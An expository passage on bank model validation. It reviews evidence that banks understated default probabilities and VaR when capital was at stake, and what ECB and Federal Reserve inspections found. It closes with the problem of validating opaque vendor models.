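*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) is the strongest study of PD models. It uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million for 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 large ones had chosen to use their own models.

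Those 45 banks could not switch all their loans at once, because supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose PD determined its capital and others whose PD did not. It reported a PD for both kinds, since it needed a record of estimates to get the remaining models approved. The PDs for the second kind are what these banks estimated when their capital did not depend directly on the estimate.

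On loans where the probability of default (PD) affected capital, the banks reported an average PD of 1.8 percent, but 2.6 percent of the borrowers defaulted. On the other loans, they reported an average PD of 2.6 percent, and 2.2 percent of the borrowers defaulted. The recession of 2009 cannot easily explain the difference, because it affected both groups, and the first group's PDs were too low in each of the five years.

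The two groups might have contained different kinds of company, so the researchers also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks, one using an approved model for the loan and the other still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the probability that the company would default within a year (PD). In the same year, the PDs from approved models, which counted toward capital, were 22 to 29 percent lower than the other bank's PDs for the same company.

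The understatement was greatest where it saved the most capital. Risk weights rise steeply at low PDs and then flatten, so shaving a little off a very low PD is worth more than shaving the same amount off a high one. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under approved models into four equal groups by reported PD:

| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100, from reported PDs | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
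|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Using actual default rates would have added €34.7 billion to the capital these banks needed for the unsecured part of the loans, an increase of 76 percent. About €24 billion of that came from the supposedly safest group. This calculation is rough and uses defaults that nobody knew about when the banks made their estimates.

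Banks with less capital also reported lower PDs for the same company than banks with more. At banks with capital ratios above 16.7 percent, the understatement disappeared and even reversed. All these banks followed the same German rules on approval and yearly validation, so the rules alone did not determine how accurate the estimates were.

### Whether the banks knew

These results don't prove that anyone falsified an estimate, and the researchers say they are not alleging fraud. They found no significant change in a borrower's PD when an existing loan moved to an approved model. The understatement was worse for new loans. Among loans under approved models, PDs in 2009 fell short of the default rate by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans granted in the year after the reform than for loans granted in the year before it. A PD can be understated without any change to the formula. For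 example, a loan officer who hears that a customer's best manager is leaving can omit this from the credit file, and the bank has a reason to prefer the omission once a higher PD raises its capital requirement.

Honest banks could produce a similar pattern through competition. Suppose three banks estimate a company's PD at 1, 2 and 3 percent, and the true PD is 2 percent. The bank with the lowest estimate thinks it needs the least capital and offers the cheapest loan, so it wins the business. The register then records a PD of 1 percent, although the three banks were right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. A validator who tests the model on the bank's old loans will not see this effect, because it depends on which customers the bank attracts after it starts using the model.

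Interest rates are the main evidence against an innocent explanation. The banks charged an average of 8.8 percent on the loans with understated PDs and 7.9 percent on the others, which suggests that lenders knew the first group was riskier. But the register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only about 4 percent of their observations. The incentive explanation still seems best, because it also accounts for the link with the bank's own capital. The winner's curse probably contributed to the problem with new loans.

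The German supervisors did not see the interest rates either, but a bank's own validators can. If loan officers price a group of loans as though 2 percent of the borrowers will default while the PD model predicts 1 percent, validators can ask why before any borrower defaults.

### How a yearly validation could miss it

A careful validator could have missed much of this understatement because one portfolio contains too few defaults. Suppose a model gives 1,000 borrowers an average PD of 1 percent and the true figure is 1.35 percent, so that the estimate is 26 percent too low. The validator expects 10 defaults, and the true average is 13.5. If the validator questions the model only when 16 or more borrowers default, an accurate model will be wrongly questioned about 5 percent of the time, and this inaccurate one will be caught only about 28 percent of the time. Five years of results would raise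 the second figure to roughly 70 percent. (Both calculations assume that borrowers default independently. In practice they don't, which makes the test weaker still.)

Behn and colleagues had about 238,000 yearly observations of loans under approved models and could look at all the banks together, whereas a validator sees one bank and a supervisor examines the models one at a time.

Small samples are a poor excuse for missing the errors among the safest borrowers, however. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers a PD of 0.06 percent when their true PD is 0.53 percent, it predicts fewer than one default and the bank will see about five. A validator who questions any result of three or more defaults would catch the error about 90 percent of the time. But according to the study, validators and supervisors usually compared the average PD with the average default rate for a whole portfolio, and riskier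 loans dominate those averages. Testing each band of PDs separately would have revealed more.

The approved models were also slightly better than the others at ranking borrowers from safest to riskiest. A validator who gave most weight to ranking would have had good reason to approve a model whose PDs were much too low.

### Different banks, the same loan

A large company often borrows through a syndicate, a group of banks that share one loan. In the United States, supervisors collect data on large syndicated loans, including each large bank's PD for the borrower. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses this data from 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. It measures the gap between a bank's PD and the median PD of the banks reporting on the same loan in the same quarter.

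One bank's PDs averaged 25 percent below the median and another's averaged 69 percent above, whereas random differences would have put each bank sometimes above the median and sometimes below it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. A bank whose main regulatory capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported PDs that were 0.07 percentage points lower on average, about a tenth of the median PD of 0.7 percent for these loans.

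Some of these banks may have been more optimistic, and optimistic banks may choose to hold less capital. The researchers tested this by following each bank over time, and found that a bank's PDs were lower relative to others' when its own capital was lower. The link was stronger for private companies, about which there is less public information and banks have more room for judgment. The PDs of banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, so the PDs probably left out something the lenders knew. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same conclusions.

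This design measures disagreement, as the researchers acknowledge, and cannot show which bank was right. If every bank is too optimistic, the one that is 69 percent above the median may be the only one close to the truth. The median is also an unreliable benchmark because an average of only 2.4 of these banks reported on each loan. When two banks report, the median is halfway between their estimates, so a cautious estimate from one makes the other look optimistic. The German study is better able to judge accuracy because it includes the defaults.

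Supervisors have also asked banks to model identical portfolios. In one such exercise, published in 2012, Britain's Financial Services Authority used a hypothetical set of loans to governments, banks and large companies, and found that banks' estimates differed. The Basel Committee ran larger exercises in 2013, for both loans and trading positions. It concluded that most of the variation in banks' average risk weights for loans reflected differences in what they held, but a considerable part came from differences in the practices of banks and supervisors.

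When banks assess identical hypothetical portfolios, differences in their risk estimates can't be due to one bank having safer customers. But nobody can check those estimates against later losses, and a bank doesn't reduce its required capital by underestimating the risk of loans it doesn't own. If banks report more candidly in these exercises than in their capital calculations, the exercises will understate the effect of the incentive to report low risk. They are better suited to measuring how much competent modelers' estimates can differ when the modelers have little to gain from the result.

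That range matters to validators because a bank can lower its reported risk without making a mistake. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks calculate market risk, including the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data. Reported risk differed systematically with these choices, and banks with little equity capital chose less conservative methods. A validator who asks only whether a method is acceptable may approve them all. It is more useful to ask for the results of the alternatives the bank rejected, and whether the bank ever chose the one that required more capital.

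An individual validator cannot run Plosser and Santos's test because banks do not normally share their PDs with each other. Supervisors can run it, but only for the large banks that have to report their PDs.

### When losses exceeded VaR

Begley and colleagues studied the VaR figures of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. They counted exceptions, which at the 99 percent level should average about 0.63 in a quarter of 63 trading days. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still have the same number of exceptions.

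Over the whole period, the banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, which looks almost perfect. But the average hides two opposite errors:

| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter | Share of days the models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 | 99.0% |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 97.6% |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | 99.8% |

(The last column is the number of exceptions divided by 63 and subtracted from one.) In the five calm years before the crisis, an accurate model would have produced between 12 and 13 exceptions at each bank, but these models produced about two, so the banks were overstating their risk. A validator in 2006 would have thought the models looked too cautious, if anything.

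This agrees with Berkowitz and O'Brien, who reported in 2002 that the VaR figures of large US banks had tended to be conservative. It also fits the regulatory incentives, because a bank with too many VaR exceptions faces a higher capital multiplier, whereas American supervisors had set no specific penalty for a PD model that performed badly. But when VaR is nearly always too high, managers can learn little from it about how much risk the traders are taking today.

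Some of the caution may have resulted unintentionally from how banks measured trading profit. Suppose a desk has a VaR of $10 million and its positions lose $10.5 million, but it earns $1 million in customer fees on the same day. If the bank counts the fees as trading profit, it records a loss of $9.5 million and no exception. Banks could also overstate or understate risk unintentionally because they typically estimate volatility from the previous one to three years. VaR therefore stays too high after markets calm down and too low when they become turbulent.

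That would explain why many banks had exceptions at the same time, but not why some had far more than others. The researchers controlled for market conditions in each quarter and for lasting differences between banks. They found that when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The effect was stronger in periods of financial stress and for banks whose trading was a larger part of their business.

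A bank with weak capital may also have had a model that was failing for other reasons. Large trading losses reduce a bank's equity and often come in clusters, so one bad quarter could follow another without any change in how the bank reports risk. The results held when the researchers accounted for earlier exceptions. They also compared banks on either side of the line between the green and amber zones. A bank with four exceptions in the past year had a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five had already incurred much of the penalty, so another exception did less harm. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

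Model quality is unlikely to drop sharply between four exceptions and five, so the comparison is good evidence that incentives affect VaR figures. However, it probably rests on few cases, since the average bank had only about two exceptions a year. The sample also includes only banks that published enough detail, so the true picture may be worse if banks with embarrassing records disclosed less.

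Reported VaR normally rises after markets become more volatile, but the researchers found that it rose less at banks with low equity. This may be one way those banks underreported risk. A validator could check for it by tracking how quickly the bank updates its volatility estimates and whether the updates slow down when capital is short. The timing of JPMorgan's 2012 VaR model would have been reason enough for the same suspicion, because the model cut reported risk while the bank was over its limit.

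### Banks with stronger risk managers

None of these studies examines the validators. The closest well-known evidence on their standing is about risk management as a whole. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The index included, for example, whether a company had a chief risk officer and how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's. Companies that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

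This supports the supervisors' view that the people who check risks need influence. Pay and rank are reasonable signs of whether a risk officer can win an argument with the head of trading. The researchers measured both before the losses occurred, so hindsight did not affect the scores.

But banks choose how much power to give their risk managers. A cautious board is likely to hire a powerful chief risk officer and also to avoid the worst mortgages. If the bank then does well in a crisis, the board's caution may be the reason, rather than the officer's work. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes only the lasting differences between banks, and a board that becomes more cautious may change both its risk officer and its lending in the same year.

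The study also measures how much risk banks took, not whether their models were accurate. A bank can survive a crisis despite poor models because it made few dangerous loans, or knowingly take large risks even though its models are excellent. Even if strong risk management reduces losses, validation may account for little of the effect, since a chief risk officer can also set limits and refuse deals.

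### The missing comparison group

The German study shows that approved models, which banks had to validate each year, gave estimates that were too low when capital was at stake. This doesn't show that validation failed, because the study's two groups of loans differ both in whether the model was approved and in whether it affected capital. The study has no group of loans for which an unchecked model determined capital.

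The banks reported an average PD of 1.8 percent on loans that actually defaulted at a rate of 2.6 percent, but the data don't show whether validation made that estimate more accurate. Validation removed half of the error if the banks would otherwise have reported 1.0 percent, and none of it if they would have reported 1.8 percent anyway. The VaR study has the same limitation, because every bank in it operated under rules that required back-testing.

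The other designs have the same gap. Comparing banks' PDs for the same borrower shows which banks' estimates are lower than the others', but all of the banks were subject to supervision. An exercise with identical portfolios shows how much models differ after validation. To measure what independence adds, researchers would need to compare similar models checked by more and less independent validators, where something other than the bank's preference determined which validators each model got.

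Changes in the rules could provide such a comparison. The FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance only in 2017, six years after the Federal Reserve and OCC, so similar small banks faced different expectations in the meantime. Since April 2026, the American guidance has applied mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and researchers could compare banks just above and below that size. Both comparisons would have limitations. The guidance covered documentation, governance and many other matters as well as independence, and small banks have few models and rarely publish their PDs. Any effect of the 2026 change on default estimates will also take years to appear.

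A large bank could learn more by running its own experiment. It could plant known faults in copies of its models and randomly assign each copy to validators who work alongside the developers or to validators in a separate department. Random assignment would prevent the bank from sending its easiest models to one group, and the bank would know which faults there were to find. If one group found 50 percent of the faults and the other 65 percent, the bank would need about 170 reviews in each group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that difference from chance. With 30 in each, it would probably see a gap of four or five faults, which chance often produces.

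## Inspections: what supervisors found when they examined the validators

Inspections, in which outsiders examine models that a bank's own validators should already have checked, are the closest thing to an experiment with planted faults, except that inspectors don't know how many faults there were to find. They visit healthy banks as well as failing ones, and they can demand the data. The European Central Bank (ECB) carried out the largest published exercise of this kind. In the United States, the most detailed public audits cover the Federal Reserve's own models, and their findings resemble those that supervisors make at banks.

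### Two hundred investigations

The ECB began reviewing banks' internal models in 2016 because it suspected that capital requirements differed between banks for reasons unrelated to risk. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), its teams completed 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. Those banks held more than 85 percent of the assets of the banks it supervises directly. The teams recorded over 5,800 findings and placed about 30 percent of them in the two most severe of four grades.

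| Type of model | Investigations | Share with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and small firms | 85 | 67% on probability of default, 95% on loss given default |
| Loans to larger companies and banks | 76 | 96% on these two estimates |
| Market risk | 31 | About 60% on the VaR method |
| Counterparty risk | 8 | 60% on validation and governance |

Loss given default (LGD) is the share of a defaulted loan that the bank never gets back. It is harder to measure than the probability of default because collecting on a bad loan can take many years. Every investigation that looked at LGD for household and small-firm loans found something wrong with how the bank had calculated its past losses.

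For example, about a third of banks did not explicitly take unfinished recoveries into account. Suppose a bank has 100 defaulted loans of equal size. It has closed 70 of them with an average loss of 20 percent, and the other 30 are still in the courts and will eventually lose 50 percent. The true LGD is 29 percent, but the bank reports 20 because its calculation, though arithmetically correct, includes only the closed loans. Required capital is proportional to LGD, so it is 31 percent too low.

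These rates do not describe the average bank model. The ECB inspected nearly all approved models for market and counterparty risk, but there were too many credit models to inspect them all. It chose the credit models that covered the most lending or whose performance looked doubtful, so a high rate of faults is partly a result of the selection.

### Findings about validation itself

Besides the model inspections, the ECB reviewed how 55 banks governed their credit models, using questionnaires, documents and short visits. It recorded 45 formal findings at 21 of the banks. Fourteen of the findings concerned internal validation, more than any other subject. The ECB also noted 639 lesser departures from its expectations, of which 88 concerned validation.

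The most common weakness was incomplete testing. Banks "often" lacked suitable analyses or pass marks for back-testing, ranking power, stability, or cases where staff had overridden the model. The ECB found only "in some cases" that a bank's organizational structure failed to keep validators independent, although it has detailed rules on where validators sit and was presumably looking hard for violations. Its wording suggests that incomplete testing was a more common problem than a lack of independence.

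On-site teams also found fault with the bank's framework for reviewing its own estimates in 75 percent of the investigations of PD models for households and small firms, and in 36 percent the fault was severe. For LGD models, the figures were 81 and 47 percent. Some banks did not run the minimum set of tests. For trading models, regulatory back-testing was among the subjects with the most findings, so at some banks both the test and the model were flawed.

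The ECB believes that governance and validation generally affect capital requirements less than modeling choices do, but it admits that it cannot demonstrate this. The two effects are also hard to separate, because a good validator changes modeling choices.

### How an inspection team worked

Each team combined ECB staff, staff from national supervisors and some outside help. The bank had to supply its data in a standard form, and the team ran a common set of checks on it. Model experts from the ECB and from a national supervisor that had not taken part then checked the draft report against the ECB's methodology, so that similar faults would lead to similar findings. Later, specialists compared the finished reports and sometimes added findings.

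This procedure explains much of what the teams found and the validators missed. Some faults appear only under tests that the bank never ran. For example, a rating grade should contain borrowers of similar risk. If half the borrowers in a grade have a PD of 0.5 percent and the other half 1.5 percent, the average is 1 percent and the grade will pass an ordinary back-test. The fault matters when the bank starts to attract more of the riskier borrowers. About three quarters of banks had no regular process for checking whether their LGD grades were uniform in this sense.

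Other faults are visible only to someone who has examined many banks. To value money recovered years after a default, a bank must discount it at some interest rate. In 30 percent of cases banks used a fixed rate, in 19 percent the rate in the loan contract, and in most of the rest a base rate with or without an addition. A validator who sees only one of these choices, with a few pages of justification, may reasonably accept it, but an inspector who has seen them all knows that the choice affects the result. Banks also based their cautious estimates of LGD on different recession years, even when they lent to similar customers in the same country.

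Investigators found weaknesses in data management in 92 percent of the household and small-firm investigations. Validators who receive a cleaned file from the developer will have trouble finding these weaknesses, regardless of whom they report to.

But a finding does not always mean that a validator missed something. The ECB accepts that some findings arose because national supervisors had read the rules differently before it took over, or because no detailed guidance existed. A validator was not careless to approve a method that the national supervisor had also approved. About 7 percent of the findings on household and small-firm models were not based on any binding requirement, and some of these referred only to drafts.

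Validators already knew about some of the weaknesses. The ECB used the results of banks' own validation and internal audit to decide which models looked doubtful. Its totals do not separate the faults that validators had missed from those they had reported without effect. The distinction matters because more skill and more tests help validators find faults, but validators also need the power to get those faults fixed.

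After its investigations, the ECB prepared 253 binding decisions, and 74 percent of them contained at least one limitation, which restricts how the bank may use the model or changes its results until the bank has fixed the fault. Most repairs were due in under 18 months. If a limitation raises a bank's capital requirement, the bank bears the cost of the extra capital until it makes the repair. JPMorgan's reviewers also attached a repair plan to their approval in 2012, but the traders faced no penalty for ignoring it.

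### The effect on capital

The ECB estimates that the limitations it imposed, together with model changes it approved during the review, raised risk-weighted assets under the inspected models by 12 percent, or about €275 billion. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and positions, each multiplied by its risk weight.) At the basic 8 percent requirement, banks would need roughly €22 billion of capital to cover that increase. The average bank's main capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points.

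In its press release, the ECB (2021) took this to mean that banks held more risk than they had estimated. That is probably correct, and it agrees with the statistical studies of capital models, but the size of the underestimate is less certain. A limitation is often a cautious addition used in place of a proper estimate, so it may exceed the error it covers. In addition, 81 of the 200 investigations also reviewed changes that the banks had requested, so some of the increase may have come from changes they would have made anyway.

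The ECB concluded overall that banks could keep using their models, although it made a severe finding in nearly every LGD investigation. A model can break several rules and still be better than a fixed risk weight that treats all borrowers alike.

### When the supervisor builds the models

The Federal Reserve also uses models extensively. Since the 2008 crisis it has run a yearly stress test that projects each large bank's losses and revenues in a hypothetical recession and calculates how much capital would be left. In 2016 the test covered 33 banking groups with more than 80 percent of the industry's assets. The Fed could stop a bank that fell below the minimum from paying its planned dividends, so errors in the models could be costly.

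SR 11-7 was written for banks, but the Federal Reserve's director of supervision expected his own staff to meet it. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog, checked whether they did. Its 2015 report, *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing*, describes a validation unit with about 85 reviewers, all of whom had other jobs. They had eight weeks to examine the models and three more to check the fixes before returning to those jobs.

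Developers kept changing the models after the reviewers had left. Some reviewers looked at these late changes the following year, after the results were public, and others did not know about them. The validation unit had itself found that models that changed substantially at this stage had a much higher risk of error.

One team decided not to validate a vendor model because it was widely used and therefore trusted, and did not give this reason in its report. SR 11-7 required the same rigor for vendor models as for any other. Wide use is also weak evidence that a model is sound, since each user may be relying on the others.

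The Inspector General's staff also interviewed ten reviewers. Nine described something that had limited their work, such as late data or poor documentation, but only three had mentioned any limitation in their reports. A senior official reading the other reports would have thought the validation more thorough than it was. Reviewers seem to have left out the limitations because the report form had no section for them. The Federal Reserve added one within months.

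The validation unit had already compared itself with SR 11-7 and reported that its staffing fell short of large banks' practice. A second internal review found "fundamental weaknesses" in how the Federal Reserve governed the models, and noted that its examiners usually issued formal demands for correction when they found similar problems at a bank. To their credit, the validators criticized their own organization, but they had less success in getting it to act.

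The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016) that when the 2015 models went into use, 24 high-risk findings were either unresolved or had repairs that nobody had validated. Another 71 findings, which were less serious, had been open for at least a year. The director of supervision, to whom both the developers and the validators reported, could allow developers to postpone a repair, sometimes for sound reasons, such as a lack of data or a change too large to rush.

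### Errors in a chain of models

GAO's main criticism was that the Federal Reserve tested each of its component models but had not worked out how uncertain the final result was. Federal Reserve staff replied that the system was largely additive, so testing the components was enough. GAO disagreed because the result is a ratio of capital to assets, and some loan-loss models affect both.

The staff's reply would be weak even if the system's output were simply the sum of its component models' outputs. Suppose ten component models each have a typical error of $1 billion. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is √10 times as large, or about $3.2 billion. If all ten share an assumption that makes them err together, it is $10 billion. Testing the components one at a time cannot distinguish between these cases. The Federal Reserve's models did share such an assumption, because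 nearly all of them drew directly or indirectly on one model of how banks' balance sheets would grow. The Federal Reserve's validators had asked in 2014 for a test of how that model affected the final ratios, but the developers had not run it by July 2016.

A small error in a model's loss projection can decide whether a bank passes a stress test. For example, a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets might end the hypothetical recession with $48 billion of capital, against a minimum of $45 billion. If its models projected loan losses of $40 billion, raising that figure by just over 7.5 percent would make the bank fail (ignoring tax).

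American Banker's *GAO All But Endorses Fed Stress Tests, Dashing Industry Hopes* quoted a consultant who called the recommendations "tweaks". They were minor compared with the redesign of the tests that banks had hoped the report would justify. As evidence about validation, however, the 24 high-risk findings still open in live models are harder to dismiss.

### What the Federal Reserve changed

The Federal Reserve replaced its part-time reviewers with a mostly permanent staff, led from its Minneapolis branch, who could examine changes year-round. It also moved to a two-year cycle, so a major new model normally spends a year under review before it counts. The uncertainty analysis took longer. In 2020, GAO's *Federal Reserve Recommendations* still listed work on communicating uncertainty as incomplete. A year later, about five years after the original criticism, GAO reported that the Federal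 Reserve had set up a process to evaluate how sensitive and uncertain its results were.

The habit of leaving findings open may be harder to correct than the staffing problems. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects* (2022) evaluated a different group of the Federal Reserve's supervisory models. It recommended a formal way of tracking validation findings, with a named person responsible for each fix, which is much the same as what examiners had been telling banks for a decade.

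### The stress test as a second estimate

Large banks also had to run the Federal Reserve's hypothetical recession through their own models. The Fed and each bank therefore estimated the same quantity from the same scenario and largely the same loan data, which was benchmarking on a scale that no internal validator could arrange.

The two estimates differed in a consistent direction. In the tests from 2013 to 2015, GAO found that banks' own models left them with more capital than the Federal Reserve's did in a substantial majority of cases. The average gap was between 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points, depending on the measure. (Some of these comparisons use scenarios that banks designed themselves and in which they could assume dividend cuts, which widens the gap.)

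The gap shows that results depend heavily on the choice of model, but there is no way to tell which side was right, because the modeled recession never happened. Each side also had reasons to favor the results it got. A bank's own result counted in the decision on its dividends, and GAO worried that banks could make their tests milder through small changes that no examiner would recognize as manipulation. The Federal Reserve listed conservatism among its modeling principles, and a supervisor takes more blame for a bank that fails than for one that holds too much capital.

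The pattern across banks is more useful than any single gap. If the Federal Reserve's estimate is about 1.5 points lower than the bank's own at each of 20 banks, the likely cause is general, either the Federal Reserve's caution or optimism across the industry. If the gap is 1.5 points at 19 banks and 4 points at the last one, that bank's model warrants a closer look. The model may be optimistic, or the bank may have unusual customers whom its own model describes better than one built to treat all banks consistently. Examiners have to inspect the model to find out which, because the comparison only identifies the outlier.

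Agreement between the two sides' estimates would be even harder to interpret, because both learned most of what they know about severe losses from the 2008 crisis. If the next crisis starts somewhere else, their estimates could match closely and both be wrong.

For years the Federal Reserve published only a general description of its models. Several banks told GAO that they could not work out why their results differed from the official ones, and that they might hold extra capital to be safe. Federal Reserve staff answered that banks would use the details to pass the test without reducing their risk, and they also feared that banks would copy the official models. The second argument is the stronger one here, because a second estimate is useful only if it comes from a different model. If every bank adopted the Federal Reserve's method, the gaps between the results would disappear without anyone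 learning anything new.

In 2025 and 2026 the Federal Reserve nevertheless proposed disclosing the models. The audit reports provide a good case for disclosure, because they show that developers left some faults unrepaired for at least a year after internal reviewers reported them. Disclosure would also give the banks' own staff, hundreds of motivated outside checkers, a chance to find errors. But they would be motivated to look only for errors that raise their banks' capital requirements, and a bank that noticed a model understating its losses would have no reason to report it.

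### What a count of findings can show

Inspectors record where a model differs from a standard. Nobody observes the losses that repairs prevented, so a total of 5,800 findings is weak evidence of how much safer the banks became. The total also depends on how inspection teams group problems. The ECB's 445 data findings on household and small-firm loans contained 505 separate shortcomings, because some teams put two problems into one finding.

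The ECB may have found many faults because the models were bad or because its inspectors were demanding. It had reason to be demanding, since it had spent more than four years on its largest supervisory project ever and a short list of faults would have been awkward. The change in risk-weighted assets is a better measure than the number of faults because every euro of it had consequences for a bank, but the ECB decided that figure too. Comparing later defaults with the banks' estimates from before and after they repaired their models would provide an independent check.

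Less is public about inspections in the United States, because examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential. The public learned what examiners had told Silicon Valley Bank only because the bank failed. The number of validation findings open on the Federal Reserve's own models in 2015 is public, but no such count is available for any healthy American bank.

Supervisors could learn much more from inspections, with little extra work, by recording which faults the bank's validators had already reported. Suppose validators found 30 faults in a set of models, inspectors working separately found 40, and 24 were on both lists. The validators then found 60 percent of the inspectors' faults. If they found the same share of all faults, the total would be about 50, including four that neither group found. The true total would probably be higher, because faults that are hard for validators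 to see tend to be hard for inspectors too. The bank would still have an estimate of what its validators miss, which neither the ECB's totals nor the American audits provide.

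## What a bank can learn about a vendor model it cannot open

Inspectors at euro-area banks could demand the data behind a model and run their own tests on it. A bank that licenses a probability of default (PD) model from an outside firm usually can't do this. The bank's validator sees only the applicants' details that go in and the PDs that come out. That is enough to find many faults, but some don't show up until borrowers default, and even then a small bank may have too few defaults to detect them.

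### What the vendor keeps back

RiskSpan, a consultancy that validates vendor models for banks, lists the usual obstacles. The validator can't interview the developer or read the code. The documentation is inadequate, the vendor supplies no data or evidence from the model's development, and it is unclear what the custom settings do. The vendor may also change the model without telling the bank.

The faults a validator can miss depend on what the vendor withholds. Without the code, a validator can't find an error like the one in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, where the formula divided by a sum instead of an average. Without the training data, the validator can't tell whether the sample included a recession or customers like the bank's own. Without access to the developers, the validator can't ask which variables they tried and dropped. If the vendor updates the model without notice, the validation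 report describes a version that the bank no longer uses.

Settings are a problem because the bank chooses them without seeing how the model uses them. Suppose a loss model has a "stress factor" that the bank raises from 1.0 to 1.2. If the factor multiplies only the probability of default, expected losses rise by 20 percent. If it also multiplies the share of each defaulted loan that the bank loses, they rise by 44 percent.

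Vendors write their manuals for a wide range of users, to explain the screens and the output. RiskSpan advises each bank to write its own documentation, covering what it uses the model for, where the inputs come from, and why it kept or changed each default setting. In RiskSpan's experience, a vendor will probably refuse to disclose algorithms and code, but the bank can get most other information about the model by asking.

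### Three versions of the vendor clause

In their guidance, the Federal Reserve and the OCC (2011) told banks to require evidence from the vendor about the model's components, design and intended use. The agencies also expected vendors to provide test results, state the model's limits, monitor its performance and report the results to clients. A bank was expected to validate its own use of the product, which included checking whether the vendor's data resembled the bank's customers. The agencies also wanted the bank to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to have a plan in case the vendor closed or ended the contract.

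The Federal Reserve now covers vendor models in two paragraphs. It still treats validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis as sound practice, and wants a bank to document and justify any customization. It describes what a bank should understand about the model but no longer lists what the vendor should provide.

The final guidance that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued on 3 December 2026 allows banks to use alternative tests when they have limited access to a model's internal workings, according to *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026).

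| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) | RBI (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the vendor | Development evidence, test results, limits and assumptions | No list; the bank should understand the design, data and performance | The bank may adjust its inquiries and contract terms if information is unavailable |
| Tests when the vendor withholds the inside | More sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | None named in the vendor section | Comparison with set benchmarks, back-testing, checks of stability and robustness |
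| Responsibility | The bank validates its own use | The bank's staff or outsiders validate the product | The bank is accountable for the outcomes |
| End of the contract | In-house knowledge and a contingency plan | No specific provision | No uniform standard for contracts |

The RBI's June draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), was stricter. It would have required contracts to give banks enough technical documentation to validate the model, audit rights for both the bank and its supervisor, and terms for ending the arrangement. Banks would also have had to validate the model themselves, even if the vendor supplied a certificate. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reported that the final version kept this last requirement. That may be right, but the article may have described the draft, because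 its account of who approves high-risk models matches the draft and contradicts Kumari's.

According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, the RBI set no deadline for adopting the principles. If a vendor doesn't disclose enough, the bank must identify the resulting risks and put "necessary mitigants" in place. The draft listed limiting the model's use as an example of a mitigant, but only for AI models.

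The RBI's approach seems the most realistic of the three, because it sets out what a bank should do after a vendor has refused. It also makes refusal easier, since the vendor can now point to the bank's permitted alternative. The 2011 guidance gave banks a better argument in negotiations, which American banks may miss if it ever worked.

### How much vendors disclose

Becker's *Black box blues* describes a dispute that began when the Federal Reserve warned banks to validate third-party risk models properly before the next stress tests. Banks asked vendors to open their models, and the vendors refused to varying degrees.

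ProSight, a financial industry association, surveyed banks on model risk shortly before SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance (ProSight 2026). Only 2 percent of respondents thought vendors did very well or extremely well at describing the hidden parts of their models, compared with 1 and 3 percent in the two previous years. Almost half said that at most a tenth of their vendors obtained an independent validation and supplied evidence of it.

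When a vendor's documents or tests fall short, 54 percent of respondents record a validation finding, 49 percent reconsider the model's risk rating, and 44 percent monitor the model more often. Fourteen percent said they stop using the vendor. But 96 percent had not ended a vendor relationship for this reason in the past three years, which ProSight attributes to the cost of building a replacement. Vendors presumably know they are unlikely to be dropped.

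In an earlier round of the survey, RMA (2024) asked 100 senior risk officers, mostly at North American banks, where vendors' documents were weakest. Seventy percent named assumptions and limitations, 68 percent data and inputs, and 66 percent the explanation of the design. Asking the vendor rarely helped. About 65 percent made up for the gaps by comparing the model with another one, reading published research, monitoring performance more closely, or restricting the model's use.

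All these figures come from the customers. Nobody asked the vendors, who might say that banks request documents they never read. The association also promotes contract clauses as a remedy, so it has some interest in results that show a problem. Still, the answers have barely changed in several years, and they are consistent with Becker's account.

### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis needs no help from the vendor beyond access to the model. The validator invents an applicant, notes the PD, changes one fact, and runs the model again. If the hidden formula is a logistic regression, this can reveal a great deal, because the formula can be rearranged as

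ln[PD / (1 − PD)] = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Raising one input by one unit changes the left side by that input's coefficient. If every input enters the formula this way and the vendor reports unrounded PDs, a validator could recover a formula with 12 inputs from 13 well-chosen applicants.

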